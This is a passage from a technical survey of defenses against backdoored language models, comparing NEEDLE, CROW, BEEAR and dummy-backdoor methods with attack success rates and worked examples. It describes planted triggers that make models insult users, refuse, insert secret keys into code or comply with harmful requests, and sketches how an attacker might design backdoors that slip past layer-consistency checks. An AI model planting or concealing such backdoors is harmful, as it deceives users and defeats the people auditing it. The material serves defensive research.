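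The disadvantage is that the defender has to find $b$. Clean text is enough to set a range for each coordinate, but not to identify which of the many possible directions a trigger uses. An inaccurate estimate also leaves part of the trigger's effect in place. If the cosine between $b$ and the trigger's true direction is $c$, a share $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the shift remains, which is 31% even at a cosine of 0.95.

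### How NEEDLE finds the direction

Kim and colleagues tested the weight edit NEEDLE on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The defender has to know the trigger and how the attacker inserts it, but does not need the poisoned training data or a clean copy of the model.

For the insult backdoor, they take 100 ordinary prompts, add the trigger to a copy of each, and let the backdoored model answer all 200. In every layer, they average the residual stream over the tokens of each reply and then over the replies. With $\mu_t$ as the average for triggered prompts and $\mu_o$ as the average for ordinary ones, they compute

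$$\delta=\mu_t-\mu_o,\qquad \tilde b=\delta-\frac{\mu_o^\top\delta}{\|\mu_o\|^2}\,\mu_o,\qquad b=\frac{\tilde b}{\|\tilde b\|}$$

The subtraction in the middle makes $b$ perpendicular to the ordinary average. A hidden state equal to that average has no component along $b$, so removing $b$ doesn't change it.

If the planted behavior is a refusal, comparing triggered with ordinary replies would mostly measure refusal in general. For this backdoor, Kim and colleagues therefore use the same ordinary reply after both the triggered and the untriggered prompt. The two averages then cover the same words, so the difference has to come from the trigger.

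Averaging over the whole reply turned out to matter a lot. The researchers also estimated the direction at other positions and removed it without protecting refusals. These are the attack success rates for the insult afterward, in percent:

| Tokens used to estimate the direction | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All reply tokens | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Last prompt token | 100.0 | 9.0 |
| First reply token | 78.5 | 26.5 |
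| Last prompt token and first reply token | 100.0 | 30.5 |

In every row, the edit applies to all tokens, so the experiment tests only whether one token is enough to find the direction, not whether correcting one token is enough. On Gemma, one token is clearly not enough to find the direction. Kim and colleagues conclude that the backdoor shows up across the reply instead of at a single position, but the 9% on Qwen suggests that this depends on the model.

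They also translated the directions into vocabulary tokens. The insult directions gave words such as "stupid" and "idiot", and the directions for a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code gave "KEY" and "SECRET". Pieces of the trigger word "BadMagic" also appeared. The directions thus seem to represent the planted output at least as much as the trigger. That is fine when the backdoor outputs a fixed string, but a harmful policy without fixed wording has no such words to represent, and their experiments don't test one.

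### Editing the weights while preserving refusals

Attention and the feed-forward network each have a matrix $W$ that turns an input $z$ into the vector $Wz$ they add to the residual stream. NEEDLE replaces $W$ with $W-bb^\top W$, which applies the projection to every added vector, so the edited model needs no correction while it runs. NEEDLE is therefore a weight repair rather than activation-space purification in the strict sense, although the operation is the same.

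Projecting a hidden state removes everything along $b$, including what earlier layers contributed, whereas the weight edit only prevents the edited layers from adding more. NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34, so layers 1 to 11 can still detect the trigger and add its effect to the residual stream.

Removing the direction this way raised Gemma's rate of harmful replies to harmful requests by 14.01 percentage points, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions that the model uses for refusing. To protect the refusal directions, Kim and colleagues compare 100 refusals with 100 compliant answers to harmful requests. One protected direction is the average difference between the two groups, adjusted in the same way as $b$. Three more describe the main ways individual pairs deviate from it. The four directions form the columns of a matrix $R$ and span what the researchers call the refusal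 subspace.

The edit then uses only the part of $b$ that lies outside this subspace:

$$u=(I-RR^\top)b,\qquad W^{(1)}=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}$$

Since $b^\top u=\|u\|^2$ and $R^\top u=0$, the new matrix adds nothing along $b$ and exactly as much as before along the refusal directions.

For example, suppose the only refusal direction is (1, 0), $b$ is (0.6, 0.8), and a layer adds (1, 1). Simple projection turns this into (0.16, −0.12), which removes 84% of the refusal component. NEEDLE turns it into (1, −0.75), which has no component along $b$ and keeps the refusal component at 1, but its change has length 1.75, compared with 1.4 for simple projection. The more $b$ overlaps with the refusal subspace, the larger NEEDLE's change has to be. For the refusal backdoor on Qwen, the cosine between $b$ and the refusal subspace averaged 0.86, so the change has to be about twice as large as simple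 projection's.

Editing one layer changes the inputs of all later ones, which can disturb refusals again. Kim and colleagues therefore edit the layers in order and recompute the activations after each. They then make a small additional change to the feed-forward matrix to restore the refusal components as closely as possible without adding anything along $b$. They fit this change on four tokens per example, the last token of the prompt and three spread through the reply.

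In tests with the insult backdoor on Gemma, protecting one refusal direction limited the rise in harmful replies to 11.62 points. Protecting four directions limited the rise to 6.70 points, and the additional change lowered it to 5.83. Most of the improvement therefore came from protecting more directions.

### What NEEDLE removes and what it costs

Kim and colleagues tested each planted behavior with two triggers, the word "BadMagic" and a sentence giving the current year. With NEEDLE, the average attack success rate was 1.67% on Gemma and 5.00% on Qwen, compared with more than 99% on both models without a defense. CROW and BD-VAX, two defenses that don't need to know the trigger, had higher average rates than NEEDLE on both models.

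A fairer comparison is with a defense that also knows the trigger. Overwrite fine-tuning inserts it into 100 ordinary prompts and trains the model to give the normal answers. The table shows ASR for the word trigger and then the year trigger, in percent:

| Planted behavior | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, overwrite fine-tuning | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, overwrite fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 3.0 and 0.5 | 0.0 and 0.0 | 2.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 0.0 |
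| Refusal | 0.0 and 6.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 11.5 and 15.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Secret key in code | 0.0 and 0.0 | 84.0 and 91.5 | 0.0 and 0.0 | 85.5 and 90.0 |

Fine-tuning was at least as good in seven of the eight tests with a fixed reply. Its poor average comes entirely from the code backdoor, and the choice of training examples probably explains much of that. Fine-tuning used general prompts for all attacks, whereas NEEDLE used coding prompts to estimate its direction for this backdoor. The poisoned models already answered triggered requests normally when the request wasn't about code, so fine-tuning on general prompts had little to correct.

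NEEDLE's clearer advantage is that it changes the model's behavior less than fine-tuning does. The average KL divergence on ordinary prompts was 0.50 on Gemma and 0.55 on Qwen after fine-tuning, compared with 0.03 and 0.11 after NEEDLE. For the refusal backdoor, fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful replies by 12 to 19 points, and NEEDLE by 2 to 9. Scores on capability tests fell by an average of 0.48% of their original value on Gemma and 0.72% on Qwen.

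Small changes per token add up to about 9 over 300 tokens if the divergence is 0.03 per token, so the edited model is about $e^9$, or 8,000, times less likely than the original to produce one of the original's typical replies. Much of this difference may be in wording, since a model can phrase the same answer in many ways.

On Qwen, the rate of harmful replies fell by 3.74 points on average, but the whole drop came from the insult backdoor with the year trigger, where the rate fell from 57.01% to 28.49%. Across the other five attacks, it rose by about 1.2 points on average.

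NEEDLE also cut the ASR for the insult from 100% to 0.5% on a larger model, Gemma-3-12B. When the attacker had trained all the weights of the smaller models instead of a small add-on, NEEDLE reduced the ASR to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen. But all these experiments used planted strings and known triggers. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor to evade this kind of removal.

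### Which layers to edit

For the insult backdoor with the word trigger, the researchers also edited other layers of Gemma:

| Layers edited | ASR | Capability loss | Rise in harmful replies | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 34 | 3.00% | 0.21% | 5.83 points | 0.05 |
| 1 to 22 | 0.00% | 3.45% | 2.48 points | 0.21 |
| 1 to 34 | 0.00% | 4.05% | 2.08 points | 0.22 |

Starting at layer 1 removed the last few successful attacks, which fits the idea that unedited early layers can still pass on the trigger's effect, but it also reduced the model's capability much more. Kim and colleagues prefer the later layers because the trigger shifts the average activation more clearly from the middle of the model on. Estimates of this shift are noisier in early layers, so removing the estimated shift there is more likely to damage something else. In many models, early feed-forward blocks also create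 the massive activations. Editing those blocks' output matrices might disturb these activations, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The choice isn't obvious for a dangerous backdoor. An ASR of 3% means that 6 of the 200 test prompts still produced the insult. Some defenders would accept a 4% loss of capability to prevent that, particularly as the rise in harmful replies was smaller too. But even when none of 200 prompts produces the insult, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

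A direction estimated in one layer doesn't always work in another. The classifiers that Yu and colleagues trained to recognize triggered prompts worked well in neighboring layers, and after layer 17 they also worked across the remaining layers. Triggers seem to have a fairly stable effect late in these models, but early layers need separate estimates. NEEDLE avoids this problem by estimating a new direction for every layer.

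The location also differs between backdoors. In most of the models in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), information about a language-switching trigger collects at its final token in the early layers. In the smallest model, however, information about the German trigger first appears at an earlier token and moves to the final one only around layer 12. A fixed rule for which token and layer to correct would miss such exceptions.

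A defender also cannot safely estimate the direction from ordinary examples of the unwanted behavior. In the French-switching model, classifiers trained on normal French and English text labeled triggered prompts as English in most of the middle and late layers, even though the trigger still made the model write in French. Removing the direction for ordinary French in those layers could leave the backdoor intact while damaging the model's French.

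The part of a layer that the defender changes also matters. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many features of which only a few are active at once. Features in the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks reliably detected language-switching triggers, but removing them rarely stopped the switch, while removing features from the residual stream could stop it. A place where a trigger is easy to detect is therefore not necessarily a good place to correct it. NEEDLE edits the outputs of both kinds of blocks, but in 23 consecutive layers, which comes closer to correcting the residual stream itself.

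### Other ways to obtain a direction

*Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026) introduces CS-ADS, a method that steers a model's activations while it generates text. The method needs neither a second model nor a safety dataset. It relies on the observation that two prompts that both set off the backdoor can contain the same harmless meaning in different proportions.

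In simplified form, suppose that $g$ is the harmless content and $t$ the backdoor's effect, and that two prompts produce

$$h_1=0.8g+0.2t,\qquad h_2=0.5g+0.5t$$

Their difference is $0.3(g-t)$, which points away from the backdoor and toward the harmless content. The defender can therefore get a useful direction without a perfectly clean example. Zhong and colleagues report that this can work better than steering with directions from a dataset.

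A defender might also reuse a direction from another model. Kim and colleagues report that *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) showed that steering vectors can transfer if one learns a mapping between the models' activations. The mapping is necessary because coordinate 5 in one model does not correspond to coordinate 5 in another.

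*PRISM* (2026), which is about models that call external tools and not about backdoors, shows how such a mapping can work. Both models process the same harmless inputs, and the researchers fit a linear function that predicts the larger model's activations from the smaller one's:

$$A_R(x)\approx W A_S(x)+c$$

Here $A_S$ and $A_R$ are the activations of the smaller and the larger model, and $c$ is a constant vector. Both sets of activations are first reduced to the directions in which they vary most, to make the fit manageable.

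This last step could discard the direction that a defender against backdoors wants to transfer. In the two-dimensional example, 95% of the variance on clean text lies along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and only 5% along the trigger's direction, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, so keeping only the direction with the most variance would remove the trigger's direction. A defender who knows the trigger could include triggered inputs when fitting the mapping, but harmless inputs alone may contain too little information about that direction.

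## Keeping hidden states consistent from layer to layer

NEEDLE works only if the defender knows the trigger. CROW, which Min and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, needs neither the trigger nor stored statistics from clean data. It trains the model to keep each layer's hidden states similar to those of the layer before. In the original tests, CROW removed most backdoors that produce a fixed string. In later tests, it failed against several backdoors in a newer model and barely affected backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests.

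Comparing hidden states across layers makes sense in a transformer because each layer only adds to the residual stream. If the addition is small, the hidden states before and after it point in almost the same direction. CROW measures how closely they align with the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

### The diagnostic behind the method

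The premise is that a trigger causes abrupt changes between consecutive hidden states. Min and colleagues suspect this happens because the model overfits to a small number of poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues explain the large margins in image classifiers the same way.

To illustrate the premise, they ran a clean and a backdoored Llama-2-7B on clean and triggered prompts and averaged the cosine similarity between the hidden states of consecutive layers. In the backdoored model, the averages for triggered and clean prompts differed clearly in the early and middle layers. The gap was largest for the similarity between the first layer's input embeddings and its output. In the clean model, the two kinds of prompt gave similar averages, so the unusual trigger word alone can't explain the difference.

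The researchers needed triggered prompts to make this figure, but the defense doesn't use any. The evidence is fairly narrow, since the figure covers one model, one kind of trigger and two planted behaviors, an insult and a refusal. It also shows averages, so readers can't tell how often a single triggered prompt would stand out. Min and colleagues don't show the same curves after the defense, so it isn't clear whether CROW removes the differences that motivated it.

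### How CROW trains the model

Let $H_t^{(l)}$ be the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$, in a text of $T$ tokens. The consistency loss for one layer is

$$L_{\text{cons}}^{(l)}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

and the loss for a model with $N$ layers is the average

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}L_{\text{cons}}^{(l)}$$

The sum starts at layer 2, so as written it leaves out the step from the embeddings to layer 1, where the figure shows the largest difference. The code may number the layers differently.

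The defender has no triggered text, so CROW creates a substitute from clean text. It computes the gradient $G$ of the consistency loss with respect to the embeddings $H^{(0)}$, then moves every coordinate by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss:

$$H_{\text{adv}}^{(0)}=H^{(0)}+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(G)$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and 4,096 coordinates, each token's embedding moves a distance of $0.1\times\sqrt{4096}=6.4$. This perturbation changes all tokens at once, while a real trigger usually consists of only a few tokens.

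The model then processes the shifted embeddings, and CROW computes their consistency loss $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$. It updates the weights to minimize

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{LM}}+\alpha L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token loss on the clean text without the shift. The first term preserves the model's ability to write, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

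The shift and the comparison between layers happen only during training, and nothing corrects the finished model's activations when it runs. CROW therefore repairs weights, as NEEDLE does. In the experiments, it trained a LoRA adapter, a set of small extra matrices, instead of changing all the weights.

### An example with two layers

Suppose a model has two layers, and its hidden states have two coordinates. Layer 1 passes the embedding on unchanged, and layer 2 multiplies the second coordinate by 3. The model insults the user if the result exceeds 2. The last two columns show what happens if training reduces the factor from 3 to 2.

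| Input | Embedding | Output with factor 3 | Loss with factor 3 | Output with factor 2 | Loss with factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.3) | 0.018 | (1, 0.2) | 0.005 |
| Clean, shifted | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.067 | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.020 |
| Trigger | (1, 0.8) | (1, 2.4) | 0.123 | (1, 1.6) | 0.056 |

The shift lowers the first coordinate by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, because both changes make layer 2 turn the vector further. This more than triples the consistency loss. At $\alpha=5.5$, the penalty on the shifted input is 0.37 for a factor of 3 and 0.11 for a factor of 2. Training therefore favors the smaller factor unless that factor raises the language-modeling loss by more than 0.26.

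With the smaller factor, the second coordinate reaches only 1.6 when the trigger is present, so the insult disappears, even though CROW never processed the trigger. But the second coordinate also falls from 0.3 to 0.2 for the clean input. If the model needs this amplification for ordinary text, the repair makes it perform worse on that text.

### Results in the original paper

Min and colleagues tested CROW on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat and CodeLlama-Instruct, and on Mistral-7B-Instruct. They planted the backdoors with 500 poisoned instructions from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers. CROW then trained each model on 100 clean examples for five epochs, which took between 2.2 and 3.8 minutes on one A100 GPU. The clean examples also came from Alpaca, and a real defender may not have examples that match the attacker's training data so closely.

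These are the attack success rates (ASRs) on Llama-2-7B, in percent. Plain fine-tuning used the same 100 examples.

| Trigger | Insult, no defense | Insult, fine-tuning | Insult, CROW | Refusal, no defense | Refusal, fine-tuning | Refusal, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 65.00 | 21.70 | 0.53 | 94.50 | 98.45 | 19.63 |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 13.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 98.99 | 76.84 | 0.50 |
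| One of three triggers | 18.56 | 3.01 | 0.00 | 89.90 | 89.95 | 0.54 |
| Three triggers together | 63.33 | 26.13 | 2.08 | 82.16 | 46.41 | 2.38 |

CROW's results are more impressive against refusal backdoors than against insult backdoors. Two of the insult backdoors rarely worked even without a defense, and fine-tuning nearly removed them. Fine-tuning often did nothing against the refusal backdoors, while CROW left an ASR below 3% for every trigger except "BadMagic".

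CROW reduced the attack success rate to below 5% in 26 of the 30 tests on Llama-2 and Mistral, which falls short of the paper's claim that it does so consistently. The worst exception was a refusal backdoor in the larger Llama-2, which still succeeded on 25% of prompts containing all three triggers.

When the backdoor inserted a line into Python programs, CROW reduced ASR from 63.41% to 0.87% on the smaller CodeLlama. Plain fine-tuning alone reduced it to 3.07%, so the consistency loss could lower it only slightly further.

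The researchers also tested CROW on backdoors triggered by a topic rather than a fixed string. One backdoor made the model respond negatively to prompts about Joe Biden, and CROW cut its success rate from 38.09% to 0.58%. For another attack with the same topic, the rate fell from 89.10% to 3.52%.

Min and colleagues say that CROW preserves helpfulness, but this depends on the starting point. The insult backdoor had badly damaged Llama-2-7B, and CROW raised its average rating from 2.51 to 3.77 out of 10. The models with refusal backdoors were in better condition, and all three lost some helpfulness:

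| Model with refusal backdoors | No defense | Fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.18 | 5.11 | 4.54 |

### Which parts of the method matter

To test whether CROW needs the shifted embeddings, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B with the consistency loss on unshifted text. In another version, they replaced the layer-by-layer comparison with a single penalty that aligns the original and shifted embeddings. The table gives ASR in percent.

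| Version | Insult, "BadMagic" | Insult, three triggers | Refusal, "BadMagic" | Refusal, three triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 65.00 | 63.33 | 94.50 | 82.16 |
| Embeddings only | 2.56 | 9.29 | 98.00 | 30.22 |
| All layers, no shift | 1.59 | 3.21 | 48.97 | 18.82 |
| Full CROW | 0.53 | 2.08 | 19.63 | 2.38 |

Consistency without the shift removes nearly all the insults. It also leaves the model slightly more helpful than full CROW does, with a rating of 4.15 against 3.80 for the "BadMagic" insult model. The shift makes a large difference only for refusals.

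Min and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ on CodeLlama-7B. Values of $\epsilon$ between 0.1 and 1.0 made little difference. Raising the penalty weight $\alpha$ removed the last successful attacks but made the model less helpful. ASR fell from 4.35% at $\alpha=0.5$ to 0.87% at 5.5 and zero at 7, while the helpfulness rating fell from 3.95 at 5.5 to 3.50 at 7 and 3.23 at 11. The paper concludes that CROW is not very sensitive to $\alpha$. But plain fine-tuning also nearly removes this backdoor, so the test can't show how much the penalty matters against one that is harder to remove.

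### Choosing the penalty without a trigger

The refusal results suggest that the penalty's weight can matter a lot. CROW left an ASR of 19.63% for the "BadMagic" refusal, and raising $\alpha$ by 1 reduced it below 3%. The researchers could measure this benefit because they had the trigger. Defenders without it can measure only the loss of helpfulness, so they can't know that a slightly heavier penalty would stop most of the remaining attacks.

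The CROW experiments also used different penalties for different attacks, with $\alpha=5.5$ for insults and inserted code and $\alpha=11$ for refusals. CROW can run without information about the attack, but choosing these values takes some knowledge of what the attacker wants. Always using the heavier penalty would avoid this problem but would make the model less helpful.

Min and colleagues list the tuning of $\alpha$ as a limitation. They also note that they tested CROW only on backdoors planted through poisoned training data with known triggers, and that an attacker who knows about CROW might plant a backdoor that causes smaller changes between layers.

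### Reruns on newer models

In their tests of NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues also ran CROW on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, adapting the original code. On Gemma, the average ASR was 5.00%, but capability scores fell by 14.80% relative to the original scores. On Qwen, capability fell by only 4.49%, but the average ASR was 63.25%, hardly better than the 65.42% after plain fine-tuning. The table shows the results for the trigger "BadMagic", in percent. A trigger that gives the year produced a similar pattern.

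| Planted behavior | Gemma, fine-tuning | Gemma, CROW | Qwen, fine-tuning | Qwen, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 22.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Refusal | 100.0 | 24.5 | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| Secret key in code | 98.0 | 2.5 | 98.5 | 95.5 |

The damage to Gemma was uneven. In the model with the "BadMagic" refusal, knowledge scores fell only from 56.83% to 53.76%, but mathematics fell from 63.23% to 36.85% and instruction following from 70.61% to 42.70%. The knowledge test is multiple choice, while the other two require the model to write its own answers. The model also gave harmful answers to 42.06% of harmful requests, up from 6.81%, compared with 14.55% after plain fine-tuning.

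Tuning may be part of the explanation. Kim and colleagues used $\alpha=5.5$ for refusals, half the value in the original paper. On Qwen, CROW also barely changed the refusal model. Its KL divergence on ordinary prompts was 0.05 for the "BadMagic" refusal, compared with 0.33 on Gemma, so a heavier penalty might well have removed more of the backdoor.

A weaker penalty is a less obvious explanation for the code results. Min and colleagues used 5.5 for code themselves, and Kim and colleagues don't give their value. Kim and colleagues' backdoors may have been stronger, since they poisoned 40% of the training examples for the code backdoor, while Min and colleagues poisoned less than 1% of Alpaca. But CROW worked on Gemma, which was trained on the same poisoned data as Qwen. The Qwen and Gemma runs also used different 16-bit number formats, because Gemma's training failed in Qwen's format. None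 of these differences clearly accounts for the failure on Qwen.

Gemma's drop in capability may not come from the consistency loss alone either. The CROW runs used the recommended learning rate of 0.001, five times the rate for plain fine-tuning. Training on 100 short examples at that rate could damage a model by itself. Fine-tuning at the same rate without the consistency loss would separate the two effects, but Kim and colleagues don't report this test.

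Other groups have tested CROW on different kinds of attack. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, planted backdoors in adapters for school mathematics. The triggers made the models comply with harmful requests. These are the average success rates over five attacks:

| Model | No defense | CROW |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.77% | 74.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.74% | 71.72% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.18% | 78.59% |

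CROW's standard settings ($\epsilon=0.1$, $\alpha=5.5$ and 100 clean examples) thus had almost no effect. Yige Li is an author of both papers, so inexperience with the method probably doesn't explain this result. CROW didn't help in *BackdoorLLM*'s jailbreaking experiments either.

This makes it harder to interpret another finding by Min and colleagues, who applied CROW to a Llama-2-7B without a backdoor and attacked it with automatically optimized jailbreak prompts. With $\alpha=11$, the attack's success rate fell from 63% to 29%. CROW can evidently make a model more resistant to some strange inputs, but this resistance doesn't seem to extend to a jailbreak planted during training.

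Backdoors that bias a model's opinions gave a more mixed result. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B to write negatively about abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden. It assumed that the attacker controls the training, and poisoned between 5% and 100% of the data. Another language model rated the negativity of the replies from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13, and the model averaged 0.48 under the most effective attack.

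Das and colleagues ran CROW with the original code and settings and found that it moved the scores toward those of the original model but didn't remove all the bias. The model's scores on a knowledge test also fell. These results are less encouraging than Min and colleagues' results for prompts about Joe Biden, although graded ratings can detect remaining bias that a count of successful attacks would miss.

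### Why small steps should stop a trigger

Min and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for CROW. Let $\delta^{(l)}$ be the change that a trigger causes in the hidden states after layer $l$. If the change is small, a layer acts on it approximately like a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian $J^{(l)}$, so that

$$\delta^{(l)}\approx J^{(l)}J^{(l-1)}\cdots J^{(1)}\,\delta^{(0)}$$

If every layer doubled the change, 32 layers would multiply it by more than four billion. The researchers argue that keeping consecutive hidden states nearly equal limits the most that layer $k$ can stretch a change to a factor $\zeta^{(k)}$ close to 1. Then

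$$\|\delta^{(l)}\|\le\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{l}\zeta^{(k)}\Big)\|\delta^{(0)}\|\approx\|\delta^{(0)}\|$$

This works only if the factors are very close to 1. Even with a factor of 1.1 per layer, a change could grow 21-fold over 32 layers.

A more basic problem is that a function can stay close to its input and still react strongly to small changes. For example,

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$$

never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 11. Small steps between layers therefore don't guarantee small derivatives. The linear approximation is also doubtful for real triggers. Inserting "BadMagic" adds whole tokens to the prompt and moves all later ones, which is not a small change to the embeddings.

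One can avoid derivatives altogether. If no layer moves a hidden state by more than $\tau$, with or without the trigger, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\delta^{(l)}\|\le\|\delta^{(0)}\|+2l\tau$$

But this assumes that the steps are small on triggered prompts, and CROW enforces small steps only on clean text and slightly shifted versions of it. Only experiments can show whether the steps also stay small with an unknown trigger, and the results on Qwen suggest that they sometimes don't.

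### What the same limit does to ordinary text

A limit on every step would also restrict useful computation. After $N$ layers, a hidden state could be at most $N\tau$ away from its embedding. If $\tau$ were almost zero, the final hidden state of the last token would be nearly the same as that token's embedding. The model would then have to predict the next word mostly from the current one, because attention could add very little from the rest of the text. The language-modeling loss prevents this extreme, but the two losses still conflict. This conflict could explain Gemma's lower scores in mathematics and instruction following, but so could the high learning rate.

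A mild limit on change between layers leaves plenty of room for computation, but also for a backdoor. If a trigger turns a hidden state by 3° in the same plane at each of 30 steps, the cosine similarity between consecutive states is always 0.9986. The consistency loss is then only 0.0014 per step, but the final hidden state is perpendicular to the first. An attacker could try to train such a gradual change, much as the chessboard trigger spreads its effect over many neurons.

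Cosine can also miss a sudden change if one coordinate is very large. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 in two consecutive layers, and the rest of the hidden state is a vector $r$ of length 50 that reverses completely:

$$\cos\big((1000,r),(1000,-r)\big)=\frac{1000^2-50^2}{1000^2+50^2}=\frac{997{,}500}{1{,}002{,}500}\approx0.995$$

The loss is 0.005, although every coordinate except the large one has changed sign. Without the large coordinate, the cosine would be −1 and the loss would be 2. These hidden states are invented, and no published experiment seems to test whether a backdoor can hide this way.

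Massive activations make such values realistic, but only at a few tokens. At an ordinary token, 4,096 coordinates of size 0.2 have a combined length of 12.8. If one further coordinate stayed at 8 while the rest reversed, the cosine would be −0.44, so the change would show up in the loss. A fixed start marker is of little use to an attacker because it comes before any trigger. The attacker is left with tokens such as the first period in Llama-2-7B, if it comes after the trigger.

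## Substitutes for clean statistics: planted backdoors and reference models

CROW trains on clean text alone, and its failures suggest that clean text may contain too little information about an unknown backdoor. A few hundred instructions also cover very little of what people ask a chat model. In image networks, stored batch-normalization statistics gave the defender something to compare with the clean data. Several recent methods for language models create their own comparison by searching for a harmful change in hidden states, planting additional backdoors, or using other models. Almost all of them then change the suspect model's weights instead of correcting its activations while it runs.

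### BEEAR: searching for a harmful shift

BEEAR, which Zeng, Sun and colleagues presented in 2024, doesn't search for the trigger itself. It searches for an effect that a trigger might have on the hidden states. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, describe it as two alternating steps. For a harmful request $x$ and a vector $\delta$ added to the output of one middle layer, they are roughly

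$$\max_\delta\ \log p_\theta(\text{“Sure”}\mid x,\delta),\qquad \max_\theta\ \log p_\theta(\text{safe reply}\mid x,\delta)$$

The first step finds a shift that makes the model begin its reply with "Sure", as it might when complying with the request. The second step trains the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives a safe reply despite the shift.

CROW also trains on shifted vectors, but it uses the shift that makes consecutive layers differ most. BEEAR's shift is chosen to produce a particular answer, so the defender has to know which behavior is unwanted and what the model should do instead. The answer "Sure" works as a target for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but it would be useless against one that inserts a secret key into code.

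Iwahana and colleagues ran BEEAR on Llama-3.1-8B models with this kind of jailbreaking backdoor. When the trigger was a random string of letters, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 83.84% to 8.08%, but the model's helpfulness rating also fell, from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. They count every reply without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, so the model probably refused most requests, including harmless ones. For a trigger in Shakespeare's style, ASR was still 58.59% after BEEAR. These results come from a single run of BEEAR as a competitor to their own method, and other settings might do better.

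### Do different backdoors change activations in the same way?

Iwahana and colleagues' own method plants a second backdoor, called a dummy, whose trigger the defender knows. The defender then trains the model to ignore the dummy trigger, hoping that this also disables the unknown backdoor. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) had already used a similar idea in *Backdoor Collapse*. They found that the representations of known and unknown backdoors cluster together after the defender plants the known ones. They report an average ASR of 4.41% after further training to restore harmless outputs.

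The dummy method assumes that backdoors with the same objective work in similar ways inside the model. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues measured how a trigger $t$ changes the hidden state $h_\ell$ of the last token in layer $\ell$, averaged over 50 prompts:

$$\Delta_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(x_t)-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts and $x_t$ is prompt $x$ with the trigger. Subtracting the hidden state of $x$ from that of $x_t$ removes most of what is specific to the prompt. They then computed the cosine between the average changes for two triggers.

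They used two triggers of each of three types:

- the word "BadMagic" and a random string of letters
- biblical style and Shakespeare's style
- sentences that open with a subordinate clause, and questions that open with a word such as "why"

All the backdoors had the same objective, jailbreaking. From the middle layers on, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and still 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. It varied much more in the early layers, presumably because the model is still processing what the different triggers look like.

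One possible explanation for the similar changes in activations is that the last token's hidden state simply reflects the reply the model is about to give, and both triggers lead to similar replies. Iwahana and colleagues tested this in two ways. For 4 of 99 prompts, the two word triggers led to clearly different replies (a description of a script and actual code, for example), but the changes in activations were still similar. They call this test only supporting evidence because it has just four examples. They also found 16 prompts for which an optimized jailbreak suffix, which involves no backdoor, led to nearly the same reply as both triggers. The changes caused by the two triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the change caused by the suffix.

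A larger gap is that the paper reports similarity only for models that learned both backdoors in the same training run. Joint training could itself make the two backdoors alike, but someone who downloads a model plants the dummy backdoor later.

Even high similarity doesn't guarantee that removing one backdoor removes the other. Suppose the unknown trigger changes three coordinates by (3, 1, 0) and the dummy trigger changes them by (3, 0, 1), which gives a cosine of 0.9. The model complies with a harmful request if a weighted sum of these changes exceeds 2, and initially the first coordinate has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. Training can disable the dummy by halving the first weight, which lowers the sum to 1.5 for both triggers. But it can also disable the dummy by giving the third coordinate a weight of −2, which lowers the dummy's sum to 1 and leaves the unknown trigger's at 3.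 A defender who can test only the dummy would see both repairs succeed.

The dummy could also supply a direction for projection, which is otherwise hard to find without knowing the trigger, though nobody seems to have tried this. If the cosine between the dummy's shift and the unknown trigger's shift were 0.8, removing the dummy's direction would leave 60% of the unknown trigger's shift in place, and at 0.6 it would leave 80%.

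### Planting the dummy and removing it

For a downloaded model that may have a jailbreaking backdoor, the method has two steps:

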